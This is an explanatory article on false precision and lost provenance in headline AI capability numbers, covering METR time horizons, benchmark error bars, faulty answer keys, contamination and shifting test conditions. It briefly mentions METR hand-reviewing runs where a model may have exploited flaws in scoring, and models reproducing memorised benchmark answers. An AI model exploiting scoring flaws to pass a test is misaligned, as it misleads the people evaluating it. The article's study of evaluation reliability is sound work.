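# False precision in headline AI capability numbers and the loss of their derivation

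## What a headline AI capability number is and what it leaves out

A headline AI capability number is a single figure for an AI system's capability or scale that people repeat apart from the document it came from. A typical example is the 50% time horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a language model that Anthropic released in February 2026. The figure comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI models can do. It means that METR's method predicts the model will succeed half the time on tasks that take a human about 14.5 hours of work.

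METR published that estimate on 20 February and corrected a calculation mistake on 3 March, according to the change log on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The corrected estimate was about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Both the original and corrected figures stayed in use. A month after the correction, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gave the estimate as 12 hours but also quoted a METR employee, Joel Becker, who put it at 14.5.

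### The three kinds of number and their users

Benchmark scores are the oldest and most common kind. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare AI models, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. On MMLU, a test of subjects from history to genetics, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023, as Lee recounts. Developers produce many of these scores themselves and put them at the top of their announcements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for a 2026 model, opens with 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (a reasoning test) and 100% on ExploitBench (a cybersecurity test). Outside testers run benchmarks too. Epoch AI, a research group, and Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, each combine many results into an index, and government bodies such as the UK's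 AI Security Institute test models for dangerous abilities.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. It measures scale and is at best an indirect sign of ability. Developers often don't disclose it, so many of the available figures are outside estimates, a large share of them from Epoch AI. Legislators have found compute convenient because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses a compute threshold to identify the general-purpose models whose developers have the heaviest duties.

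Time horizons are the newest of the three, and METR is their main producer. They are appealing because they convert a test result into hours of human work, a unit people can understand without knowing any particular test.

Journalists, officials, investors and companies choosing a model all use these numbers, but forecasters rely on them most. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Weeks later, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 came out, she raised her prediction to more than 100 hours. She wrote that she did not take the 12 hours literally. She also relied on the cruder fact that the model had at least sometimes solved 14 of the test's 19 software tasks that should take a person longer than eight hours. Critics say other forecasters extrapolate with less care. *The Most Important Charts in AI are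 Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons derived from METR's and Epoch AI's numbers with what OpenAI and Google report about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the derived horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

### False precision and provenance

False precision means stating a figure more exactly than the method behind it can support. In a technical post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gave the corrected Opus 4.6 estimate as 11 hours 59 minutes. The minutes are harmless there, because METR was comparing the outputs of different calculations and a reader might want to reproduce them. But as a statement about what the model can do, "11 hours 59 minutes" is absurdly precise when the range is 5 to 66 hours, and even "12 hours" is much more precise than the evidence supports.

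Rankings can be falsely precise even when they contain no decimals. A note for METR on how people misread the original time-horizon paper, written by one of its main authors, put the horizon of the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 at around 4 hours 49 minutes. He added that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and argued that with errors of that size, it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

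Provenance is the record of where a number came from: its source, version, date, method and later corrections. It is separate from precision. A number with far too many digits but full provenance is much better than a sensibly rounded number with none, because a reader who can find the method can work out how many of the digits to believe. METR's page documents provenance well. It has a dated log, which includes the March correction, and since May 2026 it has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks then in use. Copying only the figure into a slide leaves out both the log and the notice.

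### What goes missing

When people repeat a capability number, they can leave out its definition (what the test measured), its conditions (how the testers ran the test), its uncertainty (how precisely the result is known) and its version (when it dates from and whether anyone has since corrected it).

The "12 hours" is how long the task would take a skilled person, not how long Claude can work unattended, a misreading that METR addresses first in its list of common questions. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The "50%" is also part of the definition, and it is easily lost. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a page that republishes the figures, summarises a model's result as the longest task that the model can complete, and only the method section describes the curve of success probabilities from which the figure comes. "Can complete" is wrong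 because a model's success varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours by METR's estimate, and on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The definition also includes the kind of task. METR's tasks are mostly software work, and the METR note reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model must operate a computer by looking at the screen.

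The conditions of a test include the scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its steps), the number of attempts, the limits on time and text, and how suspicious successes are handled. METR's staff choose a scaffold for each model after trying it on a small practice set, run every task several times, and review by hand the runs in which the model may have exploited a flaw in the scoring. Another team could make other reasonable choices and get a different number. The human results used for comparison also depend on test conditions. METR's contractors are experienced professionals who start each task without prior context, and METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire two hours.

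Developers sometimes report a score with the conditions under which it was obtained. Further down the launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for an earlier model. The three scores in the post's opening paragraph come with no such detail and no margin of error.

The version of a test is short to state but is perhaps the detail most often dropped. The text of that post calls the mathematics benchmark "FrontierMath Tier 4", while the chart label is "FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)". A reader who misses the "v2" may compare the 98% with a score from an earlier version. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of time-horizon tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated its results. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%,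 although the models had not changed. METR changed the tasks again in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The additions include tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original set, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Both figures for Opus 4.6 therefore come from an older test.

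Losing the definition probably does the most harm. Readers who don't see the range think the number is more precise than it is, and those who don't see the version end up with an outdated belief. But readers who don't see the definition are wrong about what the number measures, and a better estimate of the horizon won't correct that.

### How much a confidence interval covers

People often misunderstand the uncertainty even when it is printed next to the number. The 12 hours is a point estimate, the single best value that a method gives. The 5 to 66 hours is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a procedure whose ranges would contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Suppose METR assembled a fresh set of similar tasks a thousand times, tested the model on each set and calculated a new interval each time. If the procedure works as intended, about 950 of those intervals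 would contain the true horizon.

The 95% describes how often, over many uses, the procedure produces an interval that contains the true value, and it holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016), a guide to common statistical mistakes, lists as an error the reading that the true value has a 95% chance of lying within a particular interval, such as 5 to 66 hours here. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of studies that tested how people interpret such results, found that a high proportion overstate how certain it is that an interval contains the true value. It also found that people make fewer mistakes with intervals than with bare significance tests, which is a decent reason to keep reporting them.

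The condition about assumptions matters because there are two kinds of error. Chance error varies in size and direction from one repetition to the next. It comes from the luck of a particular run and from which tasks happen to be in the set. Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed the 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. Using more tasks reduces this kind of error. Systematic error pushes results the same way every time, and using more tasks of the same kind does not reduce it. METR thinks its contractors, who are new to each project, probably need longer than a professional who knows the work. If so, the human times are too long for comparing a model with that professional, and so is every horizon calculated from them. The mistake that METR corrected in March was also systematic. Correcting it lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and an interval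 calculated with the same faulty procedure could not have revealed it.

A confidence interval covers only the errors that its method models. METR computes its interval by repeatedly resampling tasks and attempts from its data, so the interval reflects chance in the selection of tasks, which METR considers the main source of uncertainty. But the calculation treats the human working time for each task as exact, although some of those times come from a handful of people and others are a researcher's estimate. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, tested the effect of errors in these times. The intervals widened by only 14% when the errors were random. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person's time and another's moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would change a 12-hour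 estimate to about 5 hours or about 28, on top of the uncertainty the interval already covers. The pace of progress was much less sensitive, as the time that horizons take to double changed by less than 10% in every variation.

Outside analysts face the same limit. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another reanalysis, warns that its intervals are too narrow because it lacked the raw data on human times and had to treat those times as known.

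An interval of this kind also doesn't account for the difference between what the test measures and what a reader wants to know. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, met its standard for an employee. Testing the models on more of the index's benchmarks would narrow the range around their index scores, but it would not have predicted that result.

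## How much chance and faulty questions move a benchmark score

To score a model on a benchmark, testers give it each question, and a program finds the final answer in the reply and checks it against an answer key. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 conference papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. It found that 81% relied at least partly on an exact match between answer and key, and that 17% had another language model judge at least some of the answers. An answer usually earns one mark or none. The published score is the total marks divided by the number of questions, so a model that gets 400 of 500 questions right scores 80%.

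Another set of 500 similar questions would probably have given a slightly different score. Running the same questions again might also have changed the score, because language models' output is usually partly random.

### The margin on a single score

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. When every answer is simply right or wrong, the formula is short:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

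The standard error of a benchmark score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For 80% on 500 questions, that is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the result is 80% plus or minus 3.5 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n.

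| Questions in the test | Value of one question | 95% margin at a score of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.3 points | ±14.3 points |
| 198 | 0.5 points | ±5.6 points |
| 500 | 0.2 points | ±3.5 points |
| 2,500 | 0.04 points | ±1.6 points |

Well-known benchmarks differ widely in size. Each year's AIME, an American mathematics competition that developers use as a benchmark, has 30 problems. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions across academic subjects.

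The decimal place in a benchmark score helps show how many questions a model got right. For example, 80.2% on 500 questions means 401 correct answers. But it adds almost nothing to an estimate of the model's ability, because the margin of error is 17 or 18 questions in either direction. On a 30-question test, a single run can't produce a score of 85%, since 25 right answers make 83.3% and 26 make 86.7%. If a developer reports 85% on such a test, the figure is probably an average over several runs.

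The formula for the interval is also less accurate on smaller tests. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results follows a bell curve, and a 30-question test has few results. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) showed in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars are too small on tests of fewer than a few hundred questions, often much too small. For example, if a model gets 30 out of 30, then 1 − p is zero and so is the standard error, as if the result were certain. But a model that would get 95% of such questions right has about a one in five chance of a perfect score on 30 of them. The Wilson interval, an older formula that handles extreme scores better, gives roughly 89% to 100% for the same result. The simple formula would also give a margin of zero for the 100% on ExploitBench in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra,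 however few tasks the test contained.

### Repeated answers and related questions

Miller (2024), who worked at Anthropic, applied methods from statistics and the social sciences to language-model tests in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, and much of the later advice on the subject starts from this article. He treated random variation from the choice of questions separately from random variation in the model's answers. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces only the variation in the answers.

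In his worked example, the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Asking each question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. Repeats can cut the variance by at most two thirds, which shrinks the margin by 42%, but that is still worthwhile. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) also argues for several answers per question, because a score from one answer each has a large variance. Treating ten answers to each of 500 questions as 5,000 independent results, however, would make the margin far too narrow.

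Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the model's "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. At zero, the model gives nearly the same answer every time. On a true/false test, it then always gets right a question it would otherwise answer correctly 60% of the time, and always gets wrong one it would answer correctly 40% of the time. In his example, this triples the part of the variance that comes from the questions, and asking the same questions again can't reduce that part.

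Questions that share material provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Reading tests, for example, often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of them wrong. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which accounts for the correlation between results within each group of related questions. With Anthropic's models, the clustered error was three times the simple standard error on DROP, a reading test of 9,622 questions on 588 passages. It was nearly twice the simple one on MGSM, which repeats 250 arithmetic problems in several languages, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test.

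*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how badly ordinary error bars can fail when testers ignore groups of related questions. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems for one small model to solve from GSM-Symbolic, a collection of school arithmetic problems in which many questions share a template and differ only in their details. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The ordinary error bars had almost the same width in both cases, and with ten templates the supposed 95% intervals contained the right value only 51% of the time.

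Software tasks were much less alike. All 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from just 12 code repositories, but for a typical system the repository explained only about 3% of the variation in results. Forty tasks from two repositories still gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. The number of groups is therefore a poor guide to how much precision is lost, and testers need to measure how similar the results are within a group.

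### Comparing 80% with 82%

People mostly use benchmark scores to say that one model is better than another, and for that they need the margin of error on the difference between the scores, not the margin on each score. Suppose model A gets 400 of 500 questions right and model B gets 410. Their standard errors are 1.79 and 1.72 points. If each model had answered its own random set of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.79² + 1.72²), or 2.48 points. B's lead would be 2 points plus or minus 4.9, a range from 2.9 points behind A to 6.9 points ahead.

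Both models usually answer the same 500 questions and find many of the same ones hard. A paired comparison uses this by looking at the difference on each question. Suppose both models are right on 366 questions and both are wrong on 56, while B alone is right on 44 and A alone on 34. Only the 78 questions on which they disagree contribute to the difference in their scores. The standard error of that difference becomes √((78/500 − 0.02²) / 500), or 1.76 points, so B's lead is 2 points plus or minus 3.5, which ranges from 1.5 points behind to 5.5 ahead. Pairing narrows the range by almost a third without adding any questions, but the range still includes zero.

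The same two scores can also reflect a clear difference between the models. If the models disagree on only 20 questions and B is right on 15 of them, as might happen with two versions of one model, the margin of error falls to 1.7 points and the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. A reader who sees only "80%" and "82%" can't tell which case applies without the results for individual questions, or at least the correlation between the two models' marks, which Miller asks developers to publish. Task-by-task results are often public for SWE-bench Verified, and Qiu found them for 135 submitted systems.

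Many popular tests have too few questions to reliably detect the differences that people read into their scores. Miller calculates that a test needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points, under assumptions he considers reasonable. He puts the smallest difference that a 198-question test could reliably detect at 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. A lead of one or two points on a test of that size is therefore weak evidence about which model is better.

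### Whether the questions are a sample

All of these margins are based on the assumption that the questions are a random sample from a larger population, which Miller calls a "super-population" and describes as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. Whether that assumption makes sense depends on what the score is for.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates two quantities that evaluators often treat as one. As the trade publication ExecutiveGov summarises them, benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across a broader population of similar ones. If difficulties are again evenly spread, as in Miller's example, a test with 500 questions, ten answers to each and an average score of 50% has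 a margin of error of about 1.1 points for benchmark accuracy and about 2.8 points for generalized accuracy. For a model that always gives the same answers, the margin for benchmark accuracy is zero.

There is a good argument for treating the questions as a fixed set. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) points out that anyone who repeated the evaluation would use the same problems, so their differences in difficulty are not sampling noise. If the claim is only that B beat A on this published test, an interval for the wider population of questions is wider than it needs to be.

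A second objection is that hardly anyone draws benchmark questions at random. Bean and colleagues found that only 7% of the benchmarks they reviewed relied on random sampling alone, while 12% relied entirely on material that was easy to get. Humanity's Last Exam is an extreme case. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how its organisers offered prizes for questions and rejected those that leading models of the time could answer. After about 70,000 attempts and several rounds of review, 2,500 questions remained. It is hard to say what, if anything, these questions are a sample of, but it certainly isn't expert knowledge in general.

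But almost nobody cares about those 500 particular questions. People repeat "80% on SWE-bench Verified" as a statement about programming, so the margin of error has to allow for programming tasks that happened not to be in the test. The population margin is therefore the better default for a headline number. The questions weren't randomly sampled, so even this wider margin is too small for the claim people want to make, because it leaves out any bias in how the questions were chosen. The narrower margin would understate the uncertainty even more.

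### How often error bars appear

Most papers leave the reader to work all this out. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences from 2018 to 2024, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. That figure is approximate, because when a second reviewer independently checked 46 of the papers, agreement across the whole questionnaire was only moderate. It also doesn't directly measure what companies do when they announce models, and no comparable count for model launches seems to exist.

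Miller wrote in 2024 that error bars were "noticeably absent" from ordinary question-and-answer tests, and named Meta's report on its Llama 3 models as a recent exception. He thought Meta's error bars were probably too narrow for reading tests, because Meta had ignored the fact that some questions shared a passage, and probably too wide for tests with partial credit.

Humanity's Last Exam lists GPT-5's score as 25.3 ± 1.7, which shows how little space a margin of error takes. The simple formula gives the same margin for a score of 25.3% on 2,500 questions. Its organisers warn that small changes in scores near zero are weak evidence of progress, because models sometimes guess correctly. The ±1.7 covers only chance, and this test has a larger source of error.

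### Wrong answer keys

Benchmarks contain mistakes, and a model can lose marks for sensible answers to faulty questions. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) checked 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. Weighting the subjects by size, they estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions had errors. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions they checked were faulty. Some questions had no correct option, others had several, and some had lost part of their text when software copied them from a website. In one logic question, two options give the same formula, but the one with fewer brackets is marked wrong.

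If models always lost the mark on MMLU's faulty questions, none could score above about 93.5%. Lee observes that the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and that AI companies have stopped reporting their MMLU scores. He suggests that the remaining differences could be random noise. Sampling error can't fully explain them, because MMLU has around 14,000 questions and the margin of error on a score of 90% is only about half a point. Faulty questions are a bigger problem, because they could account for more than half of the 10 points lost by a model that scores 90%. A rival that scores two points higher may answer more questions correctly, or it may match the answer key more often where the key is wrong.

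The ceiling is approximate because models sometimes match a faulty answer key. Gema and colleagues found that some models scored at least as well on faulty law and formal logic questions as on sound ones. They suspect that those models had memorised the test, a form of contamination.

Faulty answer keys can also change how models rank, though the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. When Gema and colleagues removed the faulty virology questions, one version of Llama 3.1 rose from eighth to joint first among the ten models they compared. But only 43 questions remained, and the models' scores on them ranged from 86% to 93%, a difference of three questions, so chance could easily have produced the new ranking.

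Newer tests do not clearly have fewer faulty questions. Before publishing Humanity's Last Exam, the organisers hired students from leading US universities to solve a sample of 200 questions and settled disputes with the question writers. After removing or revising the kinds of question that had caused problems, they repeated the exercise with another 200 and estimated that experts disagreed with the official answer 15.4% of the time. With a sample of that size, the estimate has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The rate also depends partly on how disagreement is counted. For biology, chemistry and health, it was about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to count against a question.

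Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through the entire exam at the Chinese company Alibaba. They passed 668 of the 2,500 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. It would be a mistake to conclude that nearly three quarters of the answers are wrong. Many of the faults were in the written explanations, which don't affect scores, and for many of the uncertain questions the reviewers simply couldn't establish the truth. Still, the corrections moved the results a long way:

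| Model | Original exam | Corrected exam |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% |

Removing this systematic error raised every model's score by 8 to 12 points, at least four times the margin that chance alone would give on a test of this size. The corrections broke one tie but otherwise hardly changed the order of the models. They did change some of the gaps between models. For example, GPT-5.2 was 5.6 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on the original exam and 3.5 behind on the corrected one. On this evidence, faulty answer keys distort a score such as "the best model scores 40%" much more than they distort a ranking.

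The corrected figures are also somewhat uncertain. The reviewers used language models to flag suspicious questions and suggest repairs, which may have biased some answers towards those that models tend to produce, although human experts made the final decisions. The paper also reports the gains to two decimal places, even though the figures in its table and text differ by up to 0.7 points for the same model.

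Other recent audits have found faults on a similar scale. The team behind Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, revised 28 of its 89 tasks between versions 2.0 and 2.1, according to *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model. On MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) ran five copies of an AI auditor over 1,047 questions. For 279 of the questions (26.6%), at least four of the five copies found a fault. Physicians agreed that there was an error in all seven of their reviews, which is encouraging but a very small check on 279 flagged questions.

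Audits can miss faults as well as exaggerate them. The Jais team checked the 15 question sets it used for its own model. For about half of the items it removed, at least two of its AI judges attributed the fault to a wrong answer in the key. Its method could not detect a fault in any question where all the selected models' answers matched the key. When the key is wrong, these matches raise scores, and an audit that starts from the models' failures will leave those questions in the test.

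## How contamination, test conditions and selection change a benchmark score

A confidence interval around a benchmark score reflects only random variation. It would be no wider if some of the answers had been in the training data, if the testers had allowed the model ten times as much output per question, or if the developer had tested 27 versions and published only the best score. Any of these can change a score by more than the reported margin of error.

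### How answers get into training data

Developers train language models on large amounts of text and code from the internet, so a benchmark made from public material may already be in the training data. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 tasks taken from real bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A model receives the report and the code as it was before the repair, and must write a change that passes tests it can't see. The human repair, the project's release notes and the benchmark itself are all public, so a developer can train a model on the answers without meaning to.

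Developers sometimes train on benchmark material deliberately. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI said it had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in the training of a preview version of its o3 model. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, scored the model on a "semi-private" set of tasks, so the model had probably trained on similar tasks rather than the ones used to score it.

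Benchmark creators can password-protect their files and can also add a canary string, a unique run of characters that lets model developers find and remove the files before training. The string protects only copies that contain it, and people who paste a question into a forum post usually leave the string out.

### Ways to detect contamination

The most direct check for contamination is a fresh test of the same kind. If a model scores 90% on the old questions and 80% on new ones that are equally hard, memorisation probably explains some of the gap. But equal difficulty is hard to confirm, and slightly harder new questions would produce the same drop in a model that had memorised nothing. A fresh test can also miss contamination if the developer trained on many close imitations of the old questions, since that would raise both scores.

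Some organisers keep some test questions private from the start, as Humanity's Last Exam did, so they can compare results on the public and private questions. This works only as long as the private questions don't leak.

A date cut-off takes less work because nobody has to write new questions. Testers compare a model's results on tasks published before its training data ends with its results on later ones. But the later tasks may be harder or may resemble old ones, and the developer may have kept training the model after the stated date. The method also needs recent tasks, and SWE-bench Verified has none for current models because all its tasks come from a collection released in 2023.

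A memorisation probe tests whether a model can recite something it should never have seen. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a probe in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had each task's description, the human-written fix and the hidden tests, and 15 turns to try different ways of drawing out details. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5's questions had not leaked too much of the answer.

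All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a task's description and fix when given only the task's ID.

This is strong evidence of exposure, but a poor measure of how much the exposure raised the scores. A model may partly remember a repair it can't recite, and it might have solved some tasks without having seen the repairs it can recite.

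### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

After the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. It selected 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a detail of the solution that the description didn't. For example, one task needed a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so many valid repairs failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

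The 59.4% is the share of faulty tasks among 138 that OpenAI chose because a model had struggled with them, so it doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are about 16% of the full 500. If no model could pass those 82 without having seen the answers, a model that hadn't seen them could score at most about 84%, only three points above the record at the time.

Inside knowledge seems to have helped. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One of them required a new parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the software it was repairing, might have added that parameter around version 4.1. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the full benchmark, but this is only a rough guide to the effect of contamination, because the model may have guessed some of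 the 31 solutions correctly, and memory may also have helped with easier tasks.

OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, so it stopped reporting them and advised other developers to do the same. Its evidence justifies distrust of small gains near the top, especially because faulty tests and contamination push the score in opposite directions by unknown amounts. The review does not show that exposure explains most of the recent gains, because it gives examples of remembered tasks but doesn't count them or compare scores on remembered and unfamiliar tasks. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, although the same probe found some contamination there too. Those cases were rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete repair from memory.

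### The same test under different conditions

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that the scaffold has a large effect on tests of models working as agents, particularly for weaker models. Many models' scores jumped after Epoch AI improved its own set-up for SWE-bench Verified, according to gu-log's blog post *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

Even the computer's memory limit can change a score. If an agent's program briefly exceeds this limit, the system may shut it down, and the model fails a task it could have finished. Anthropic measured this effect by running Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026) reports that reasonable differences in settings moved scores by about 2 percentage points, and extreme ones by up to 6. Anthropic advised scepticism about any lead below 3 points until the testers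 have documented and matched their settings.

Developers have not tested their models under matching conditions. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* traces how Anthropic's settings for SWE-bench Verified changed from model to model. Anthropic turned reasoning off for Claude 4 and seems to have kept the same set-up for Opus 4.5, whose score was an average of five trials. For Opus 4.6 it turned reasoning on and averaged 25 trials, and for Opus 4.7 it went back to five. OpenAI was more consistent but used only 477 of the 500 tasks. A model that solves 80% of those 477 could score from 76% to 81% on the full set, depending on how many of the other 23 it solves. Headlines that ranked the two companies' models a point apart were therefore based on scores from different tests.

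Limits on the length of a model's work can lower its score. Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces typically a little shorter than a word. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, a model that reaches one million tokens without submitting an answer gets no credit for the problem. Epoch AI raised the limit tenfold to that level in November 2025, after noticing that models were reaching the old limit more and more often, according to the change log of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

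Connection failures can lower a benchmark score. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on 48 of the hardest problems in July 2025, 8 of them ran into network errors or timeouts and were generally counted as wrong. The published result was 2%, plus or minus 2 points. Those 8 problems could have added as much as 17 points, which the margin doesn't account for. But the model would probably have failed most of them, since it solved almost none of the others.

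Conditions can also change during a launch. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's advance copy of its GPT-6 Astra announcement gave a score of 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while the live version gave 99.99%. In the same post, the score shown for a rival model, Claude Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours, then rose to 83% the next day. OpenAI said adjustments between the draft and final version were normal. Astra scored 99.9% in ARC Prize's own test, but only with a particularly powerful set-up.

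Despite these problems, developers' own scores have some value. Epoch AI compared developers' reported scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, with its own runs for models released between 2023 and 2025. Most agreed closely, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation was rare. The finding is much less reassuring about agentic tests, because GPQA is a question-and-answer test that needs no elaborate scaffold.

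### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

When OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, the model scored "a shade over 25%" on FrontierMath, while earlier models from OpenAI and Google had scored less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). On 18 April 2025, Epoch AI published a score of about 10% for the version OpenAI had just released (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*). Chance can't explain the 15-point gap, because its margin of error is about 7 points, given the numbers of problems the two tests probably used.

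One certain reason is that the two tests used different models. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was not the model it had previewed in December. OpenAI had tuned the released version for chat and other products and given it less test-time compute, the computing a model uses while working on an answer. The released model also scored lower on ARC-AGI-1, with 41% on low effort and 53% on medium, compared with the preview's 76% at its lower compute setting and 88% with the limits lifted. Some of that fall may be due to the preview's training on ARC-AGI-1 material, so it is not a clean measure of the effect of compute.

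Epoch AI said three other factors "might be" responsible. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, allowed more test-time compute, or tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. The change of problems alone is unlikely to explain the gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 right answers. If the larger set included all 180, the same 45 answers would have earned 15.5% even if the model had failed every new problem.

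A comment by Elliot Glazer, a mathematician at Epoch AI, also helps explain the gap. He pointed out that OpenAI's announcement of o3 had contained two scores, one of at most 10% and another of at least 25%. Epoch AI's later result was close to the lower score, but people remembered the higher one. Glazer didn't know how OpenAI had obtained the higher score, but he suggested some combination of extreme compute, tools, scaffolding and majority voting, in which a model answers many times and submits its most common answer. He was fairly sure that the public couldn't get such performance from the model.

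The 25% score in o3's demonstration most likely came from a different model than the one people could buy four months later, and from much more computation on each problem. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each factor contributed. The score was therefore a misleading guide to the product's performance, though it was accurate for the demonstration.

Some observers suspected contamination instead. The problems were supposed to be new and unpublished, but OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to part of it. Epoch AI admitted in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had not explained this access when it announced the partnership, and that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known the details. This was a serious failure of disclosure, but it does not show that OpenAI trained on the problems. The known changes could explain the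 lower score without contamination.

Neither figure is comparable with a current FrontierMath score. Epoch AI released a second version in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. GPT-6 Astra's 98% also comes from the harder Tier 4.

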